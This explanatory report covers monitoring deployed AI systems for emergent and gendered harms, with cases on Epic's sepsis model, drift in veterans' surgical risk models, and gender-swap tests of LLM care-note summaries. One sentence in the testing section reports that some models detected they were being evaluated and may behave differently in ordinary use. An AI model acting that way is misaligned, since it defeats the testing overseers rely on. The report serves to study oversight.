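# Monitoring AI systems after deployment for emergent and gendered harms

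## Why some harms appear only after an AI system is in use

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system and its effects on people after the system has gone into use. It can run continuously or at intervals. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, can monitor it from the inside. So can the deployer, which uses the system in its own work, as a hospital does with a prediction model it has bought. Researchers, journalists and regulators can do part of the monitoring from outside, using their own tests and surveys and reports from the people affected.

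One reason to monitor AI systems after release is that some harms do not exist, or cannot be seen, on the day of release. An emergent harm arises later, from scale, feedback, new uses or a changed setting. A gendered harm falls more often or more heavily on people of one gender, or takes a form tied to gender. Many harms are only one of these. For example, a recruitment tool may score women lower from its first day, which a competent test would catch. Harms that are both emergent and gendered are harder to detect, because a harm that grows within one part of the population can leave the overall figures almost unchanged.

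### What testing before release leaves out

Developers now commonly test AI systems before release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) accept that such tests are valuable but explain why they fall short. Testers work in controlled settings, and real use is more varied than any tester anticipates. The same system can also give different answers to the same input. A model is often part of a larger product, surrounded by other software and human routines, and the usual benchmarks do not measure the whole. Some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in ordinary use.

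The number of test prompts also limits how confidently testers can rule out rare failures. Suppose they run 10,000 prompts typical of real use and see no failures. By a statistical rule of thumb (divide three by the number of trials), they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, but they can't conclude that it is zero. If only 300 of those prompts resembled ones that women over 65 would write, testers could be equally confident only that the failure rate for that subgroup is below 1 in 100. A large test can therefore provide weak assurance for a small group. These calculations also assume that the prompts resemble real use, which may be true at release but not later.

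### How harm emerges

That slippage is called drift: a change over time in a system's inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or in its performance. Statistical algorithms can detect some of it. The simplest case is a change in inputs. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a large sample of messages to OpenAI's chatbot by topic. Requests for information grew from 14% of messages in July 2024 to 24% in July 2025, according to Harvard Gazette's *The fear* (2025). A set of test prompts from July 2024 would give too little weight to factual questions by July 2025.

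The relation between inputs and outcomes can shift while the inputs look the same. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and Munsch, 2023), a study of software that guesses gender from first names, points out that "Andrea" is typically a woman's name in the United States and a man's name in Italy. If a company builds its system on American names and then expands into Italy, the correct answer for the same name changes.

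Sometimes the system itself changes. A provider may replace the model behind a chatbot without changing its name or interface, so a deployer's earlier tests cover a model that is no longer in use. Rao and colleagues report that people at NIST's workshops said they had trouble keeping up with vendors' releases. An update can also let the system receive a new kind of information. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) examines voice input, which carries the speaker's pitch and therefore a clue to gender that typed words may lack. In the paper's survey, at least 23% of respondents in every usage group said they would use chatbots more if they could talk to them, so a voice feature could reach many people quickly.

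Users also find purposes the provider did not plan for. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) consider the frameworks for anticipating misuse immature, and write that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. One attendee at the NIST workshops said that people can train a released model further on their own data and use it to generate child sexual abuse material, and that many organisations do not monitor for this.

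Some harms develop slowly, through feedback between a system and its users. *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) combined 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people and found that men used generative AI more than women in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations. The paper argues that if this gap lasted, providers would train later systems on data that underrepresented women's preferences and needs, which would widen the gap further. This is a forecast, and newer figures on ChatGPT weaken the premise that the gap will last, at least for that product. But no test before release could detect this kind of feedback, because it develops over several generations of a system.

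Heavy use alone can reveal harms that testing missed, even if the system hasn't changed. By July 2025, people were sending ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day, according to the Harvard Gazette. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages would occur about 2,600 times a day, but a test of 10,000 prompts would almost certainly miss it.

### What practitioners told NIST

In March 2026, NIST published AI 800-4, a report by Rao and colleagues at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They started with 23 papers, held three online workshops in April and May 2025, and expanded their reading to 87 papers. One workshop was for 33 federal staff, one was for 26 outside experts, and the third had 157 attendees. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' statements and excerpts from the papers by theme. The report describes what practitioners find difficult, but it does not test whether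 any monitoring method works. How often a topic comes up depends partly on who attended and which papers the reviewers chose.

The map has six categories. Functionality monitoring checks whether a system still works as intended, and operational monitoring checks whether the service runs steadily across its infrastructure. Human factors monitoring covers how people and the system interact, including whether the system is transparent to them. Security monitoring covers attacks and misuse, compliance monitoring covers laws and standards, and large-scale impacts monitoring covers broad downstream effects on human flourishing.

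None of the six is about how harm falls on different groups. One attendee asked how to make sure that "certain groups aren't disproportionately experiencing an adverse event", and the authors placed the question under large-scale impacts. That placement is slightly odd, since a loss of accuracy that affects only women is a functionality problem, and harassment with an image generator is misuse. The authors also limit monitoring to the system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out indicators about society. This keeps the subject manageable but gives little attention to people who never use the system, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger alters.

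Much of what Rao and colleagues collected applies directly to gendered harm. Practitioners have no agreed methods, and attendees said it was often unclear what to measure or what to do after finding an anomaly. Practitioners also lack outcome labels, which are records of what turned out to be true, such as whether a patient had the disease, used to check a system's predictions. Rao and colleagues quote a paper that describes these labels as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. There may never be a label for a chatbot's advice on a marriage.

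An attendee remarked that it "changes the stakes" whether a system's users are children, doctors or people in elder care, but practitioners struggle to find out who the users are without collecting identifying information. Incident databases, which gather reports of particular harms, do not make up for this missing information. They work badly when a harm is spread over thousands of people and may be invisible in the life of any one of them. For example, if an advertising system shows women slightly fewer well-paid jobs, no single woman has an incident to report.

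### Kinds of gendered harm

That advertising example is a harm of allocation, in which a system gives people of one gender fewer jobs, loans or services. Finding it requires comparing who received what, and the person who lost out usually doesn't know. Worse performance for one gender is easier to measure if someone has the right answers. Lockhart and colleagues had them because they had asked 19,924 authors of social science articles for their gender. They found that genderize.io, the most popular tool for guessing gender from names, mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men.

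Demeaning portrayal means output that presents a group as lesser, or only in a few narrow roles. A single output is seldom enough to establish it. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) collected characters that ChatGPT invented, and the non-binary ones were mostly called Alex, Taylor or Jordan, while the women were often Emma or Sarah. The names aren't demeaning, but they illustrate the method, because the pattern appears only when someone collects many outputs and counts. Abuse is different because a person directs it at a victim. The main example is non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images of a real person, including AI-made ones, that someone makes or shares without that person's consent. The victim need not be a user, so even a provider that knows its users very well may know nothing about her.

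AI systems can harm men, transgender people and non-binary people as well as women. When an advertisement goes mostly to women, men lose the chance to apply, and men and boys can be the targets of sexual images. In the study by Lockhart and colleagues, genderize.io mislabelled 57% of transgender people. It also mislabelled every non-binary person, because its only labels are male and female.

Gender also combines with other traits in ways that an average over all women hides. The tool's error rate was 4.6% for the whole sample, but 13% for Chinese men and 43% for Chinese women. It was also higher for people with disabilities than for others. Age also matters to gender gaps in the use of generative AI. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed British survey data from 2023 and 2024 and found the largest gaps in personal use, above 45 percentage points, among younger,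 digitally fluent people who worried a lot about the technology's risks to society.

### How a monitor finds out anyone's gender

To compare women's results with men's, a monitor must first know each person's gender. A hospital or benefits office can check its records, which are usually fairly complete. But these records hold an administrative category, which may be out of date or differ from how a person identifies. Lockhart and colleagues note, for example, that official US birth statistics record no babies as non-binary. Most consumer products have no administrative records of their users' gender.

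Asking people is the best way to learn how they identify, but some will not answer, and those who do may differ from those who do not. The organisation also then holds one more piece of sensitive information. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, OpenAI does not collect users' gender and estimates it from first names.

Software that guesses gender from names starts with a reference list, such as the US register of baby names, and calculates the share of people with each name who are women. If 77% of the people called Leslie on the list are women, it gives each new Leslie a 77% probability of being a woman. Many analysts then label every Leslie a woman, which is wrong for the other 23%. Lockhart and colleagues argue that more data cannot remove this error, because a name does not determine a person's gender. They advise analysts to use the probabilities to estimate totals and to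 be wary of labelling individuals.

Such errors can systematically make a gendered harm look milder than it is, especially among people whose names the tool often misclassifies. Suppose a harm affects 3 in 1,000 women and 1 in 1,000 men, in a population with equal numbers of each, and the tool has the error rates found for Chinese names. Each labelled group would then include both women and men. The monitor would measure about 2.6 cases per 1,000 people labelled women and 1.7 per 1,000 labelled men, so a threefold difference would look like one of about 1.6.

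OpenAI uses a stricter rule, accepting a name only if more than 95% of people with that name have the same gender. OpenAI cautions in its data dictionary that the resulting category is "not self-identified gender". The rule produces fewer wrong labels but leaves out everyone whose name is ambiguous. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) omits countries from its comparison if the method cannot classify the names of at least half of active users.

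Surveys avoid the need to guess people's gender, and they can reach people who never use a system but are harmed by it. They depend on honest answers and good sampling, and they often include too few people from small groups. In a survey of 1,000 adults, a group that makes up 1% of the population has about ten members, too few for a useful percentage, so analysts tend to merge the group with others or drop it. Non-binary people are often left out of the data in this way. Records with only two gender categories also leave them out, and inferring gender from names excludes them by design. A monitor who finds no sign of harm to non-binary people has often not checked for it, and could not have done so with these data.

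### ChatGPT's changing users

The mix of people using an AI system can change considerably after launch, as it has for ChatGPT. In early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched, roughly 80% of its weekly active users had typically male names, the Harvard Gazette reports. Among users whose names could be classified, 37% had typically feminine names in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. By June 2026, users with typically feminine names accounted for most usage worldwide, by OpenAI's count.

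Accounts of the same shift often cite another figure, 42%, which does not belong in this series. Jackson (2025), in *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*, gives it as women's share of visitors to the ChatGPT website, and Price (2025), in *WSJ*, explains that it is a monthly average for November 2022 to May 2024. The series based on names started near 20% and had reached only 37% by January 2024, so it could hardly have averaged 42% over those months. Price's estimate for phones is lower still, with women accounting for 27.2% of ChatGPT app downloads between May 2023 and November 2024. Comparing 42% with 52% mixes two different measurements and probably understates the change.

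The gender gap in use seems to have closed for ChatGPT in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found in February 2026 that 44% of men and 44% of women used it, though more men than women used Gemini, Copilot and Grok. The picture is less clear across chatbots and countries. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis of web traffic by the OECD's AI team, shows men ahead of women in most of the countries it covers. The gap is fairly small but widened again in 2026, and the analysis leaves out people who use only the apps. *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026) describes a synthesis of 76 sources in which 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI, and in which the narrowing had stalled since early 2025. The rise in women's share of ChatGPT's users is well supported, but the claim that they are now a majority worldwide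 depends on OpenAI's own data and on a method that can infer gender only from some names.

Even without an exact figure, a shift of this size can change the measured rate of harm. If a harm affects 3 in 1,000 women and 1 in 1,000 men, as in the earlier example, and the system never changes, the overall rate is 1.4 per 1,000 when women are 20% of users and just over 2 per 1,000 when they are 52%. A monitor who watched only the overall rate would see it rise by almost half and might look for a fault in the latest update, when only the base rate, the share of women in the population being measured, had changed.

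## Hospital prediction models whose accuracy changes over time

Hospitals are among the settings best suited to post-deployment monitoring because they record each patient's sex and eventual outcome. People monitoring a prediction model can use these records to calculate how often it was right for women and for men, and repeat the calculation as the model ages. Yet health systems commonly adopt such models without first checking them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

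### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model covering 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the model's scores with records of who developed sepsis, which happened in 7% of stays. They used an alert threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At that threshold, the model flagged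 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight of them to find one case.

The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The Michigan team measured 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributes the difference to how each group defined sepsis and its onset. Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. The first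 version of the model also used antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent predictive accuracy probably came from doctors who already suspected sepsis. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little use to patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

The model's weakness was there on the first day and was not caused by drift, so a hospital could have found it by testing the model on its own patients before switching on the alerts. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on the patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. If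 accuracy varies that much between hospitals, it can also vary within one hospital when its patients change.

Alerts from a sepsis prediction model rose quickly at US hospitals in early 2020. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts in four health systems. Three weeks before their first COVID-19 cases, the hospitals held 10,159 patients and the model produced 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after, they held 6,634 patients, 35% fewer, and the model produced 1,363 alerts a day, 43% more. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

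Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so these figures do not show that it fell. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept many healthier patients away and would explain some of the rise. But even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have come to only 14%. The rest of the rise must reflect sicker patients, a model that responded badly to a new disease, or both.

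Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that each hospital could tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. Most alerts were still false: with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so one hospital cannot safely copy another's setting. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

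The same study's fairness audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major differences beyond those that tracked each group's rate of sepsis. However, the audit covered only the period just after each site adopted the new version, and it measured accuracy for each group by AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks patients within the group. If the model scored every woman ten points too low, the AUC for women would stay the same, because their ranking would not change, but fewer women with sepsis would reach the alert threshold.

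### Gaps that change as a model ages

Researchers have documented for years that clinical models lose accuracy over time, and have more recently begun asking whether they lose it equally for everyone. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* used the term "fairness drift" for performance that changes differently in different groups, and raised the question of when it would justify pausing a tool.

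Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied changes in model accuracy using the records of 1,739,666 operations on US veterans between 2013 and 2023. They trained three models on operations from 2013 to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days. The design followed a risk calculator that American surgeons use when advising patients. They then applied the models, unchanged, to every later operation and compared their accuracy each quarter between women and men and between Black and White patients. No one used these models in treatment, so the study can show how their accuracy would have changed but not whether patients would have been harmed.

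Davis and colleagues also ran an updated version of each model. They used a drift detector called Adwin to monitor calibration, meaning how well the predicted risks matched the actual rates, for all patients together. When calibration worsened, they recalibrated the model by adjusting its predicted risks using recent cases, a smaller change than retraining it from scratch. Over the decade, they recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

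All three unchanged models became less accurate. They started out 9 to 12.5 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, and this gap widened in all three. But the higher accuracy overstates how well the models worked for women, who had fewer complications than men. A model can be right about most people in a low-risk group by predicting that nothing will go wrong. In the 2013 test data, the share of readmissions that the readmission model caught was 14 points lower for women than for men. For pneumonia, the share caught was 18 points lower, though the data included so few women that the difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 to 34 points.

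Updating brought the accuracy gap between the sexes back to near its original size in the readmission model, slowed the gap's growth in the mortality model and made no difference to it in the pneumonia model. Without updating, the pneumonia model also lost accuracy faster for Black patients than for White patients. Updating improved its accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. Updating also restored the readmission model's overall accuracy, but the model then identified a smaller share of readmissions than it had at the start.

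In one case, updating the pneumonia model left a wider calibration gap between men and women than leaving it unchanged would have. The unchanged model's calibration worsened for men and held steady for women, so the gap narrowed. Updating improved calibration for both, but more for men, which widened the gap again. Someone monitoring only the size of the gap would have preferred the unchanged model, although it was less well calibrated for both sexes. Davis and colleagues think the cause is probably the imbalance in numbers, since men accounted for about ten of every eleven operations. Women's share of operations rose from 7.6% in 2013 to 11.5% in 2023, but a detector run on all patients together still responds mostly to data from men.

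### Detecting a decline in one group

To detect a change in a deployed model's accuracy, a hospital first needs a baseline. It can get one by running the model on its own patients without sending alerts and recording the results separately for women and men. The developer's figures may not be a suitable baseline because, as the Michigan test showed, they may use a definition of the disease that the hospital would not choose.

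The hospital then has to decide what to measure, and overall accuracy is a poor choice for rare events. About 2.3% of the veterans' operations led to pneumonia, so a model that never predicted pneumonia would have been right 97.7% of the time. Sensitivity, the share of confirmed cases that the model flagged, shows how many it missed. The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of cases that occurred divided by the number the model predicted. If the model gives each of 200 women a 5% risk, it predicts 10 cases. If 15 occur, the ratio is 1.5, and the model is underestimating their risk. The two measures can give different answers about which group is worse off. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* treats the choice of a fairness measure as a policy decision, because the trade-offs in emergency triage differ from those in routine screening.

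An invented example shows why the hospital must split the results by sex. Suppose it has 1,000 confirmed cases of a disease each year, 300 of them in women. The model's sensitivity stays at 80% for men but falls from 78% to 66% for women. Overall sensitivity is the average of the two, weighted by their shares of cases:

- before: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 78% = 79.4%
- after: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 66% = 75.8%

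Because women make up 30% of cases, a 12-point fall for women lowers the overall figure by 3.6 points. A hospital that investigates only when the overall figure falls by five points would not investigate, even though the number of women the model misses each year rose from 66 to 102. If women made up 10% of cases, the overall figure would fall by only 1.2 points.

Monthly figures jump around by chance, so the hospital also needs a way to tell a real decline from a bad month. Control charts, which factories have long used to catch faults in production, do this. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until together they become convincing:

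S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + x_t - k)

Here x_t is the number of women's cases the model missed in month t, k is an allowance for ordinary misses, and S_t is the running total, which can never fall below zero. The hospital raises an alarm when S_t reaches a chosen level, h. With 25 confirmed cases a month among women, the model would miss 5.5 on average at the old sensitivity and 8.5 at the new one. Halfway between them is 7, a sensible value for k. While the model works as before, the total keeps sinking back towards zero. After the decline, it climbs by an average of 1.5 a month. Five months might look like this, with h set at 6:

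| Month | Missed cases, x_t | Running total, S_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 (alarm) |

No single month here is strong evidence that the model has changed. Even in the worst month, which had 10 misses, an unchanged model would do as badly or worse by chance about once in 30 months. If the model's sensitivity for women suddenly fell to 66%, this chart would take about 4.4 months on average to raise an alarm, and the model would miss about 13 more women in that time than it would have before the drop. With no real change, the chart would give a false alarm about once in 14 years. A single chart for both sexes would detect the drop more slowly, because the three extra misses a month would be added to about 17 expected misses instead of five or six.

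Monitoring smaller groups takes even longer. If the hospital tracked women over 65 and saw only five confirmed cases a month among them, it would need five months to collect the 25 cases that the chart uses at each step. The average delay would grow from 4.4 months to 22. Even with more than 1.7 million operations, Davis and colleagues had too few cases per quarter to compare racial groups other than Black and White patients.

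Watching many groups, by contrast, leads to more false alarms. A hospital that ran 20 such charts on separate groups of the same size would get one about every eight months. Raising h from 6 to 8 would make false alarms roughly a third as common, but would add more than a month to the average delay in spotting a real decline. It makes sense to pick a few groups in advance, for medical reasons or because of past problems, and to treat a surprise in any other group as a lead to check on new cases. The results from Davis and colleagues call for the same caution, because they tested many gaps without correcting for the number of tests, although they did use a stricter significance threshold than usual.

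An alarm does not show what caused it. A laboratory may have changed how it records a test, women arriving at the hospital may be older than before, doctors may be diagnosing the disease differently, or an update may have changed the model. To check whether an update is responsible, a hospital can keep the old version running silently after replacing it, as the four health systems did with Epic's model. If both versions get worse on the same patients, the update is unlikely to be the cause. The hospital should also decide in advance who may switch a model off. Marcus Schabacker, president of the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI, made this point to buyers in November 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

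All these calculations depend on correct outcome labels, but a model can affect the labels used to evaluate it. Wong and colleagues point out in the 2026 study that alerts may prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis includes those orders. This could make the model look more accurate than it is. Rates of recorded sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small there. Treatment can also prevent the predicted event. This problem is more severe for Spain's system for scoring the risk of partner violence.

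A case that the model misses may never be labelled as sepsis. The study's definition excluded people with sepsis who never received treatment for it. Suppose that, in the invented example, doctors recognise only half of the women's cases that the model misses. Measured sensitivity for women would then fall from about 88% to 80%, while true sensitivity fell from 78% to 66%. The decline would look smaller, and the model would seem to serve women as well as it had served men at the start. To correct for this, the hospital would have to review the records of a random sample of patients whom the model did not flag.

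### The US regulator's approach

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, which excludes some hospital prediction software. It has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). The FDA's clearest rules on model changes cover those the manufacturer plans. In a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the manufacturer describes in advance how it may alter the model and how it will test each alteration. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The agency published guidance on these plans in December 2024 and a final version in August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

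Such plans make it easier to repair a model that has drifted. But the veterans study suggests that they should require testing on each sex separately as well as on all patients together, because an update can improve a model overall without narrowing the gap between the sexes.

The FDA treats unplanned changes less strictly. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use. The guidance warns that performance may "change or degrade over time" and advises manufacturers to have a monitoring plan, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it one of its top priorities for the following 12 months.

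The older safeguard is the adverse event report, filed with the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned. Like incident databases, these reports tend to miss harms that can't be seen in any single case. A patient with sepsis who set off no alert looks like any other patient whose sepsis was hard to spot. In the invented hospital, nothing would distinguish the 36 extra women a year whom the model misses from the 66 it would have missed anyway. Michigan's nurses complained in 2020 because they were getting too many alerts, but they would have had nothing to prompt a complaint if the model had instead stopped sending alerts for some women.

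Pooling reports from many hospitals helps somewhat. If staff report one missed case in 50, a single hospital's reports about women would rise from about 1.3 a year to 2, a change the hospital would almost certainly miss. Across 100 such hospitals, they would rise from about 132 to 204 while reports about men stayed near 280, which an analyst might notice. But the same rise would appear if more women had come to the hospitals or if staff had become more willing to report, and the reports alone do not give the number of women with the disease. Sequential tests on complaints can detect a change in the pattern sooner, but they can't supply that number either. Adverse event reports might therefore prompt someone to look for a gradual disparity, but they cannot measure one.

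In September 2025 the FDA invited comments on how hospitals and manufacturers measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in patient demographics as one cause of drift and bias as one possible result. In it, the FDA acknowledges that tests on fixed data cannot predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The FDA asked what measures people use, where their data come from and what triggers a closer look, but did not ask for results by sex or any other patient group. Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and the FDA stated that the request did not propose any policy.

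The FDA (2026) opened another consultation in August 2026 with a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which covers monitoring among other topics. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the agency had also hired it to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in hospitals over time. According to Health Data Management, this work is separate from ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems, which now also accepts reports about AI.

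Yesil writes that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. The dashboards would reveal the kind of decline in the invented example only if the hospitals supplied confirmed outcomes as well as alerts, and ECRI published the results for women and men separately.

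## Care notes summarised differently for women and men

A hospital can check a sepsis model because it later learns who had sepsis. A summary of someone's care needs has no single correct version to check against, because two good summaries of the same notes can differ in many ways. Yet social workers increasingly use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to write these summaries. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* reports that more than half of England's councils use such models. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that researches AI and society, found that 85 local authorities use AI transcription tools for social care.

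A gender-swap test checks whether a model would have written the same thing about a person of another gender. The monitor runs the same input twice, changing only the person's gender, and compares the outputs. The test doesn't require a correct summary for reference.

### How the gender-swap test works

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) bases its test on real records written between 2010 and 2020 about 3,046 older people receiving care from a London council. Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), selected passages of 200 to 500 words in which social workers describe a person's needs at an assessment.

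The tester then swaps names, titles, pronouns and gendered facts, so that a widow becomes a widower. Rickman left out notes that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, for example in a history of mastectomy, because the swapped version would not describe a comparable situation. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 model to correct spelling and punctuation in the remaining notes, and then to rewrite each one for the other gender.

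Next, the tester checks that nothing else changed. Rickman discarded any pair whose sentences differed in number or length, ignoring gendered words. This check would miss a change of meaning that kept the word count, so a tester should also read some of the pairs. Rickman kept 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

Four models summarised both versions of every note: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both released in 2024, and two models from 2019, Google's T5 and Meta's BART. Each did so under six different length limits. This produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. (Press reports of 29,616 pairs counted every summary as a pair.)

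Rickman compared the summaries in three ways. The first used software to score how positive or negative each sentence was, and a regression to estimate the effect of gender on the scores while allowing for differences between notes. The second used chi-squared tests, which show whether a gap in counts is larger than chance would explain, to compare how often the summaries used words about health, appearance and other themes. The third compared the use of individual words. Because there were thousands of words to test, Rickman counted a difference only if it passed both a regression and a chi-squared test adjusted for the number of tests.

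The measuring tools can be biased too. Rickman tried three sentiment tools and dropped one because it scored the male and female versions of the original notes differently.

An invented pair shows what the comparison involves. A social worker writes: "Mrs Patel, 84, lives alone. She has diabetes and heart failure. She fell twice in March and cannot wash without help. Her daughter visits on Sundays." The swapped note is about Mr Patel and is otherwise identical. The model returns two summaries:

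- "Mr Patel has a complex medical history, including diabetes and heart failure. He has had two falls and is unable to wash himself."
- "Mrs Patel lives alone and copes well despite her health problems. She needs help with washing, and her daughter visits weekly."

| Fact in the note | Mr Patel's summary | Mrs Patel's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes and heart failure | Both named | "Health problems" |
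| Two falls | Included | Missing |
| Cannot wash without help | "Unable to wash himself" | "Needs help with washing" |
| Lives alone | Missing | Included |
| Daughter's visits | Missing | Included |

Nothing in Mrs Patel's summary is plainly false, except perhaps "copes well", and a social worker who read only that summary might not notice a problem. But one pair of summaries proves little, because language models vary their output at random. Suppose the tester generates 20 summaries of each version, and the falls appear in 17 of Mr Patel's and 11 of Mrs Patel's. A model that ignored gender would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in 12. The tester therefore needs many notes as well as repeated runs.

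### Results for the four models

Gemma's summaries described men's needs in stronger terms than women's. The word "disabled" appeared 18 times for men and once for women, "unable" 373 times against 276, and "complex" 167 times against 105. Summaries about women more often began by describing the document rather than the person, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs". In one pair of summaries, the man's listed treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's referred to "subsequent health complications".

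Words about physical health appeared 15,065 times in summaries for men and 14,391 times in summaries for women, a gap of about 5%. The gap for mental health was about 8%. With 3,702 summaries for each gender, the physical health gap is about one extra word in every five or six summaries for men. Most women's summaries therefore probably left out little, and the risk comes from the minority that left out something serious, such as a fall.

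Rickman also checked whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for men. He searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all four models, where a summary contained a term missing from its source. So the gap arose mainly because Gemma omitted women's conditions.

Both remaining sentiment tools rated Gemma's summaries of women as more positive. When care is allocated by need, a more positive summary can put someone at a disadvantage. A monitor who assumed that negative language was the harm would have missed this risk and concluded that the model treated men worse.

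Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure, but the two older models, BART and T5, showed some. BART used "emotional" 33 times for women and 6 for men, and T5 used "happy" more for men. In one pair of summaries, BART added that the woman "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs" but left this out for the man. "Unwise" appeared 12 times for women and 5 for men, too few to be statistically significant. However, Rickman points out that a single such sentence could influence a care professional.

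Rickman repeated the comparison on about 400 synthetic notes and again found differences for Gemma but none for Llama 3. The results still come from short notes about older people in one part of London. They also do not show whether Gemma did worse than a social worker would have, because the test compares each model only with itself. *Beyond Time Saved*, a framework for evaluating AI clinical documentation, notes that clinicians' own records already describe patients from minority backgrounds in more stigmatising terms, and therefore asks whether AI tools amplify, reduce or shift such patterns.

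### From wording to a care decision

Gemma's wording would leave a woman with less help than an otherwise identical man, or a longer wait for it, only if several things happened in turn. The summary must understate or omit her needs, and a care manager must rely on it without reading the full notes. The manager must then judge her case less urgent or her needs smaller, and the face-to-face assessment must fail to correct that impression.

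Rickman measured only the first of these steps. The rest is a reasonable inference, because records can span decades, which is why councils want summaries, and earlier research found that how information is presented affects professionals' decisions. Rickman expects an in-person assessment to reduce the effect but thinks it "would be optimistic" to assume that the assessment removes it entirely.

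Researchers could also test whether differences between summaries affect decisions. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) describes a way to do this with models. The method is to summarise texts that are identical except for the person's demographic group, mask the words that reveal the group, and ask a model to make a decision from each masked summary. If the decisions still differ by group, the selection or wording of the facts must be responsible. A council could run the same experiment with care managers, giving each of them one masked summary from a pair and asking how many hours of care the person needs.

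### Do newer models do better?

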